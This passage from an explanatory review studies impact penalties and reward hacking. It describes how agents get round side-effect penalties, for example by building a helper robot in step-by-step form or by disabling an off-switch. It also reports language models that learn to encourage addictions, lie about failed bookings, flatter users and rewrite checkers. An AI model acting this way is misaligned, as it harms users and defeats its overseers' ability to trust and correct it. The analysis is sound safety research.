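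These grids had a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live and die by simple rules. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, and its side effects are the changes it makes to fragile green cells that don't affect its reward. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to this game with a single auxiliary reward, which came from a network trained to compress the screen into one number. The table compares the AUP agent with one trained without a penalty.

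| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

These results are encouraging for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. But the researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, and the reduction varied widely between tasks. Even at its best, the agent disturbed some cells it was supposed to leave alone.

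### An error of limited size

Suppose a harmful plan earns g more reward than the best harmless plan and has a true impact of I. If the measure can understate impact by up to ε, the agent is sure to avoid the harmful plan only while

λ(I − ε) > g

In the terms used earlier, the margin is λI − g and the gain per unit of error is λ. Raising λ increases the margin but also multiplies the error. The largest error the design can tolerate is I − g/λ. With g = 2 and I = 5, this is 3 at λ = 1, 4 at λ = 2 and 4.8 at λ = 10. It never reaches 5, so no weight is large enough to deter a plan whose impact the measure misses completely.

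Proportional errors are easier to handle. If every impact is measured 10% too low, the effect is the same as setting λ 10% too low, so designers can correct it by raising λ. But a single λ can't correct the error if the proportion differs between actions. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step on which the agent is still running. If the penalty covers only one step ahead, disabling the switch on the first step has a recorded impact of 1, because the agent could still disable it on the next. Compared with an actual shutdown, the impact would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. Raising λ enough to correct this would make the penalty 250 times too large for every impact that is measured correctly.

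Useful plans also have some impact, which puts an upper limit on the penalty weight λ. Suppose an honest plan earns 10 with an impact of 1, a harmful plan earns 12 with an impact of 5, and doing nothing earns 0 with no impact. The impact measure may overstate the honest plan's impact and understate the harmful plan's, each by ε.

| Error (ε) | λ at which the agent is honest |
|---|---|
| 0 | Between 0.5 and 10 |
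| 1 | Between 1 and 5 |
| 1.5 | Between 2 and 4 |
| 1.75 | None |

If the designers know that the error is at most 1.5, they can set λ to 3 and be safe. A small error is therefore manageable as long as harmful plans have clearly more impact than useful ones and the limit on the error holds for both plans.

### Very small impacts

An impact penalty can be straight or curved near zero, and its shape has the same consequences as in the earlier discussion of manipulation. If x is the amount of impact and kx its benefit to the agent, a linear penalty λx keeps impact at exactly zero while k is below λ, but a quadratic penalty λx² always leaves an impact of k/(2λ). With k = 1, that impact is 0.25 at λ = 2 and 0.005 at λ = 100.

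A quadratic penalty is even weaker when combined with the stepwise baseline, because an agent can split a large change into many small ones. If the agent causes one unit of impact in a single step, the penalty is λ. If it spreads that impact evenly over n steps, the total penalty is n·λ/n², or λ/n. At λ = 10, spreading the change over a hundred steps reduces the penalty from 10 to 0.1. A recommender could shift someone's opinions this way, through many posts that each have a barely noticeable effect. Under a linear penalty, the total is the same however the agent divides up the change.

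Relative reachability and AUP both add up differences without squaring them, so their penalties are linear in what they measure. The penalties may still be nearly flat for small changes in what designers care about. For example, if an auxiliary reward is highest when users have exactly their current opinions, a slight shift in opinions barely lowers it. One auxiliary reward that changes steadily with opinions is enough to restore the linear penalty, but the agent will still cause impact if that penalty, weighted by λ, is smaller than the benefit.

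### One plan in a million

Suppose the measure is exactly right for all but one of a million plans. That plan has an impact of 100, which the measure records as 0. The average error is 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001, which a designer would probably consider very small. But if the plan earns more reward than any other plan with no recorded impact, no λ will deter the agent, because the plan's penalty is zero whatever λ is.

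Raising λ can even make an honest agent switch to such a plan. Suppose the honest plan earns 10 with an impact of 1, and the plan in the blind spot earns 8 with no measured impact. The agent chooses the honest plan while 10 − λ exceeds 8. Once λ passes 2, the penalty on the honest plan's small, correctly measured impact makes the disastrous plan score higher, so a designer who raised λ from 1 to 3 as a precaution would cause the disaster.

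Testing on random plans is unlikely to reveal the problem. A designer who checked 1,000 plans would have a 0.1% chance of finding the bad one, and would need about three million random draws for a 95% chance. The agent chooses the plan with the highest total reward, which favours a plan whose impact goes unrecorded. A weak agent that compares 1,000 random plans will probably never come across the blind spot, but an agent that compares ten million almost certainly will. A penalty can therefore work well for years and then fail with a more capable agent.

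A low average error therefore gives no protection, so the designers need a limit on how far the measure can understate the impact of any plan available to the agent, including plans nobody has thought of.

AUP offers no such limit on harm to other people. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options. A recommender might change a user's opinions without affecting what the recommender could achieve, and the penalty would then be zero. Designers could add auxiliary rewards that depend on the user's opinions, but they would have to know in advance that opinions need protection.

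### Building a helper

Armstrong found a way for an agent to acquire power that the penalty doesn't count. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), he describes an agent on a grid with two buttons. The blue button earns it reward. The red button is used only to measure impact, which depends on how quickly the agent could reach it. The agent can also build a second robot from parts lying nearby.

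Under the stepwise baseline, the agent can avoid the penalty like this:

1. It assembles the robot next to itself, but leaves off the legs. The agent could still reach the red button as quickly as before, so it pays nothing.
2. It programs the robot to stand still for two turns and then do whatever the agent would like it to do.
3. It attaches the legs. The robot's two idle turns leave the agent enough time to set off for the red button unhindered, so its ability to get there still hasn't changed.
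4. It does nothing from then on. Its actions are now identical to the baseline, and the penalty stays at zero whatever the robot does.

Simulating the future helps only if the simulated agent behaves as the real one does. Otherwise the agent can program the robot to preserve the agent's abilities in the simulated case and act without restriction in the real one. If the agent does nothing both in the simulation and in reality, the robot is somewhat restricted, and the penalty works much like one with the ordinary inaction baseline.

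With that baseline, the result depends on whether the penalty is for gaining or losing ability. In one of Armstrong's grids, the agent starts 8 steps from the red button and is penalized for getting any closer. To reach the blue button without a penalty, it has to take a 28-step detour. A robot can take the direct route, which passes close to the red button, in 9 steps. The agent itself is still 8 steps away, so it incurs no penalty, and building the robot is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns. The robot can't step on the red button without triggering the penalty, because the agent would then be able to get that button pressed just by waiting.

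A penalty for losing ability works better. If the agent gives the robot its only pair of legs, the agent loses its own ability to reach the red button and incurs the penalty.

| Baseline | Penalty for gaining ability | Penalty for losing ability |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, looking one step ahead | Avoided | Avoided |
| Inaction | Mostly avoided | Still works |

AUP loses most of its protection against a powerful agent, while relative reachability with the inaction baseline keeps the protection it was designed to provide. But the inaction baseline also made the agent put the vase back on the belt.

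The penalty can miss an enormous gain in power. An earlier post, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, describes a grid where some squares permanently give any robot that steps on them the ability to teleport. The penalty keeps the agent two moves away from the nearest such square, so it zigzags along a corridor to its goal. If it builds a helper, the helper walks straight onto one of the squares and teleports.

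The argument also works without a second robot. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can avoid the penalty by limiting its own future actions. In the grid with the short route, an agent that made itself unable to turn while walking could go right past the red button without ever becoming more able to reach it.

Turner agreed that the agent could make the formal measure of power come apart from its real power, and called this the main open problem in impact measurement. He saw it as a fault in a design choice, though, and so easier to fix than the problem of specifying human values. There have been several attempts at a fix:

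- **Count the robot's abilities as the agent's own.** Armstrong objects that someone would first have to define what counts as a robot. The agent could get the same result by rolling a boulder past the red button, and a boulder has no abilities to count.
- **Stop comparing the agent with inaction.** One commenter noted that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals, because the penalty doesn't distinguish people from robots.
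- **Measure the agent's ability to earn its own task reward, and penalise only increases.** This was Turner's proposal. The agent can't hide an increase in that ability by restricting itself without also giving up the benefit. Armstrong replied that it could design the helper so that finishing it on time and pausing for a turn were worth the same, in which case the comparison with inaction would again show no difference. Turner largely accepted this.

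Armstrong worked out these loopholes by hand rather than observing them in trained agents. The SafeLife agents had nothing to build a helper from, so their good results don't count against his argument. The argument matters more for agents that can write and run software, since they can easily start another program and then do nothing themselves.

### Raising λ to gain a margin

In the grids that Turner and colleagues used, reaching the goal ends the episode. The agent can't earn any auxiliary reward after that, so the penalty for reaching the goal is exactly λ. The goal is worth 1, so the net reward for reaching it is 1 − λ. At their usual λ of 0.67, the net reward is 0.33, but when λ is above 1, the agent never reaches the goal.

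The version of AUP that looked just one step ahead left its off-switch alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1. At that weight, the agent had no reason to reach the goal, and so no reason to stay switched on.

The same pattern appeared in SafeLife. Turner and colleagues normally raised λ gradually to 0.1 during training. With a final value of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. They warn that a safety method that lowers performance gives developers a reason to cut corners. A penalty set high enough to cover a large measurement error would probably have this effect.

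Turner and colleagues suggest lowering the penalty weight λ until the agent becomes useful. This is sensible if the impact measure gives harmful plans a much higher impact. Suppose a useful plan earns 0.5 with an impact of 1, and a catastrophic one earns 1 with an impact of 10. The useful plan becomes worthwhile once λ falls below 0.5, and the catastrophic plan doesn't overtake it until λ falls below about 0.056, so designers have plenty of room to stop in between. But if the measure records the catastrophe as having no impact, the agent will choose it at the first setting of λ, however high.

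Another option is to put the task first and limit how much performance the agent may give up to reduce side effects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that does this. The limit prevents paralysis, but the agent will still cause any side effect it could avoid only by giving up more performance than the limit allows.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ automatically while the agent is working. They replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and penalise actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default action. After each action, the weight changes by

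η × (loss − target)

where the loss is between 0 and 1, the target is the average loss the designers will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 5% and η = 0.1, an action with the full loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations closely matched the target.

Overman and Bayati prove that under mild conditions the agent always takes the default action once λ is high enough. This guarantee requires the overseers to score every more attractive action at least slightly differently from the default, so they can't have any complete blind spots. The formula also treats undetected damage as harmless and lowers λ in response. A limit on the average rate of violations is of little use when a single violation would be a catastrophe.

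## What trained language models do when feedback is slightly exploitable

An ideal maximiser switches to tampering as soon as the gain outweighs the margin. A language model in training writes only some of the possible answers. Software or people score these, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Training can't reinforce a manipulative answer that the model never writes, however well it would score. So the model may have a decisive incentive to manipulate for a long time without acting on it (Krueger and colleagues distinguish having an incentive from acting on it in simpler learners). Once it writes a manipulative answer that scores well, it may learn the behaviour quickly.

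### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to please simulated users in four settings. In one, users tell a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling or smoking. In another, the chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. The other two cover political questions and advice on risky choices.

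A second language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The team treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. They trained the chatbot towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with new conversations. The chatbot already had ordinary safety training and mostly behaved well at first. Within a few rounds it was encouraging addictions and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

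At first, every simulated user was exploitable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users sensible. Each user had a short profile, and the exploitable users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' bad habits while giving everyone else proper advice.

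If the chatbot can recognise the exploitable users, it can encourage only them and lose no reward from the other 98%. If it can't, it has to weigh the gain from one group against the loss from the other. Suppose encouragement gets g more reward than good advice from an exploitable user and l less from a sensible one. Encouraging everyone then increases its average reward only if the exploitable share exceeds l/(g + l), so a small enough share is harmless.

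The chatbot easily learned to recognise exploitable users. In one follow-up, the two groups' profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target exploitable users faster than when their profiles called them gullible. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with sensible ones. Williams and colleagues expect these figures to depend on how common exploitable users are, which is consistent with the calculation above.

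Their remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks. The team also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking. When only 2% of the training users were exploitable, the chatbot's scores on benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity didn't change, presumably because those benchmarks contain few users like the ones it had learned to target.

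A shorter horizon wouldn't have helped, since the chatbot had only one or two turns in these conversations. When the team tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm didn't increase much.

All of these results came from simulated users whom the researchers had prompted to reward harm, and from a booking tool that always failed. They show that targeting can emerge, but not how often it would with real users. The researchers also varied the number of exploitable users and kept fixed how strongly each one preferred the harmful reply.

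### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case with real users began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

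The primary signal penalized flattery, and the update both weakened that penalty and added a reward for flattery. Made-up numbers show how two changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose flattery loses 0.10 on the primary signal, which has a weight of 0.8, and gains 0.30 on thumbs feedback, which has a weight of 0.2. After weighting, flattery loses 0.08 and gains 0.06, so honest answers score higher. Now suppose memory helps the model flatter people more personally, which raises the gain on thumbs feedback to 0.45. The weighted gain is then 0.09, and flattery scores higher. If thumbs feedback had no weight, memory would not have raised flattery's score. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, and it has evidence only that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

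OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. A small trial with users was also positive, but such trials measure, among other things, thumbs feedback, which the model had learned to exploit. OpenAI launched the model even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

Sycophancy can also increase without crossing a threshold. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of such training. For a choice between a flattering answer and an honest one, their formula reduces to

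new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

where the reward gap is how much better flattery scores, and β is how hard training pushes towards reward.

| Reward gap | Flattery before training | After, β = 10 | After, β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 23% | 94% |

A small gap therefore has a small effect under weak training, while strong training can turn a modest gap into near-constant flattery.

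Shapira and colleagues measured how often publicly available reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and used the reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. The team then drew several answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more answers, the ones they kept became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. They conjecture that feedback favours agreement more strongly when people rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do, but they haven't tested this.

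OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a similar gap. It reports that the reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured answers containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which works out at about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. Unlike the targeted harm in the therapy experiment, the habit spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy prompt, and answers containing the words ended up in the training data for GPT-5.5. The habit grew over several generations of models before anyone found the cause.

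### A slow search and a fast rise

Other experiments follow a single exploit through training. A simple equation helps to explain what they found. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model a system that chooses between good and bad answers. If p is the probability of the exploit, their approach gives

rate of change of p = η × A × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate and A is how much better the exploit scores than the honest answer, or εG − Δ in the earlier notation. One factor of p is there because training can reinforce the exploit only when the model tries it. The other is there because the same push moves a small probability less than a moderate one.

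The sign of A determines where training ends up, and its size affects only the speed. Suppose A is constant and positive, and the model starts out using the exploit in 0.1% of its answers. Going from 0.1% to 1% takes 89% of the time needed to reach 50%, while going from 10% to 50% takes only about 1% of that time. A developer who checks the model occasionally could easily see no exploits at one check and widespread exploits at the next. If p starts at exactly zero, the model never learns the exploit.

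A model can learn an exploit quickly even when A is small. GRPO, a common method for training language models, takes a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The worst case is again a tie between honest answers. The exploit is then the only thing that makes the scores differ, so the size of A cancels out, and the model learns an exploit worth 0.001 almost as fast as one worth 1.

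Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested the effect of rarity directly. The company asked a one-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded it for using a different word in each experiment.

| Secretly rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Training steps until half contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
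| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100. "Copper" was 25 times rarer than "forgotten" but took only about four times as long. The simple equation predicts about 20 times as long, and dividing by the standard deviation would reduce that to about six times. In related experiments with the word "silver", usage typically rose from near zero to about half within 20 steps.

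The honest task also affected the timing. The model had to follow formatting rules as well, and when it could improve gradually at seven rules, half its answers contained "silver" after 77 steps. This took 38 steps when the model earned the visible reward only by following every rule at once, which it almost never managed. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the two rewards compete, so the secret one has more influence on training when the model can't make progress on the visible one.

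The company also added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" breaks. The rule made the exploit easier to learn, although it should have created a margin against it. Most answers probably contained a "v" already, so adding "silver" to them brought no further penalty.

### Giving the model a first example

If the main obstacle to exploiting feedback is finding the exploit, a few examples of it should have a large effect. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file that checks the solution, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the checker.

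Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly on this reward. The others got better at the puzzle, although the exploit was available throughout. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning, and suggests that the Qwen 3 models it used may not readily carry cheating over from one coding problem to another.

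Khalifa and colleagues then gave the models that hadn't cheated about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini. About 1.2% of the solutions cheated, though nobody had asked o4-mini to do so. Two of the larger models then cheated 80–90% of the time during reinforcement learning, but Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated. When the researchers removed the cheating examples for the most susceptible model, its cheating stayed near zero throughout the run.

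They also prepared three smaller models with 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. A larger share of cheating examples generally led to earlier cheating. In one model, cheating ended near 80% with all three shares, so the share affected only the speed. In another, cheating levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share and around 50% with the higher ones, so the share sometimes also affected the final rate, at least within the length of these runs.

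The same study has some of the most direct evidence that a margin helps. The researchers subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for cheating, while an honest solution still earned 1 and a failure 0. Even the smallest penalty brought cheating below 20% in a model that would otherwise have cheated almost every time, and larger penalties reduced it further. But a model that can't solve a puzzle still gains 0.75 by cheating under the smallest penalty. The method also needs a reliable way to detect cheating, which was easy here because every cheat involved changing a file.

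### Random errors

Rad and colleagues came closest to varying the error while holding everything else fixed. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and flipped some of the checker's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems at the first attempt. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps.

| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
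|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Performance declined gradually as long as the checker accepted correct programs more often than wrong ones. It collapsed once the checker was slightly more likely to accept a wrong program, as the theory predicts. (The theory also predicts that a penalty for moving away from the original model would smooth out this jump. The experiment didn't use one.)

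Training can tolerate a great many random errors, which do not let any particular wrong program pass consistently. But real checkers tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct programs and only 1% of wrong ones, except for one kind of wrong program that it always accepts. Its average accuracy is far better than in most rows of the table. Yet that kind of program earns 1 every time, while a correct one earns 0.9 on average, so training favours the wrong program once the model finds it.

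### More capable models and longer training

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which predates most of the work on language models, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built four reinforcement-learning environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' capabilities, including model size and training time. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability, and the true reward fell sharply.

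Later studies have often found abrupt changes during training, but they have not found an equally clear threshold in language model size. In the puzzle experiment, a Qwen model with three billion parameters discovered how to cheat on its own, while a Llama model with eight billion hardly cheated even after seeing examples. Prime Intellect found that a larger model took up the "silver" exploit slightly more slowly than a smaller one.

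*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), the largest of these studies, recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with a deliberate loophole. It measured the training step at which at least half of a model's answers first exploited the loophole. Models that cheated more often before training didn't always reach that point sooner. Models tended to reach it sooner if they were trained on easy problems first, or if they were allowed more attempts at each problem, which gave them more chances to come across the loophole.

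Chance also had a large effect on the timing. Using five complete runs to predict the typical timing in five others with identical settings gave an average error of about 24%. Deng and colleagues reduced the error to 11% with a small simulator fitted to runs that used less compute. They used the simulator to choose new orderings of the problems, which delayed widespread cheating in real training by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings. An abrupt change can therefore be fairly predictable, at least for a known loophole that researchers can already detect.

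Earlier signs may also appear inside the model. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports that before a model trained on a flawed reward visibly cheats, it learns to judge whether an answer is correct and to predict whether that answer will be rewarded.

Comparisons between finished models suggest that more reinforcement learning leads to more cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version that had further reinforcement learning, on identical tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, but warns that the comparison covers only one family of models and that differences in cheating rates between models don't establish a general effect of scale. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models in games with planted exploits and found that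 most cheated more as the games got harder.

Recent models may not need a long search to find an exploit. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that these models often work out how they will be graded and then look for an exploit on purpose, whereas older systems found one by chance. If so, the slow phase of the search offers less protection than experiments on small models suggest.

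### Varying how much an exploit pays

None of these experiments gradually raises the reward for one particular exploit while holding the model, its starting behaviour and the task fixed. Williams and colleagues varied how many users were exploitable, Khalifa and colleagues mainly varied how many examples of cheating the model had seen, and Rad and colleagues varied how often a checker made random mistakes. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether real training switches to an exploit at the point where εG exceeds Δ.

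Prime Intellect's set-up could test this cheaply, since its reward is

(1 − w) × visible reward + w × secret reward

and researchers can choose the weight w. Suppose using the secret word always breaks one of ten equally weighted rules that the model would otherwise follow, and so lowers the visible reward by 0.1. The word then pays once w exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. At w = 0.1 its advantage is only 0.01, while at w = 0.2 it is 0.12, so by the simple equation the model would learn it twelve times as slowly at the lower weight. A run of 100 steps might find the exploit at 0.2 and miss it at 0.1, and researchers who stopped there would conclude that the reward was safer than it is.
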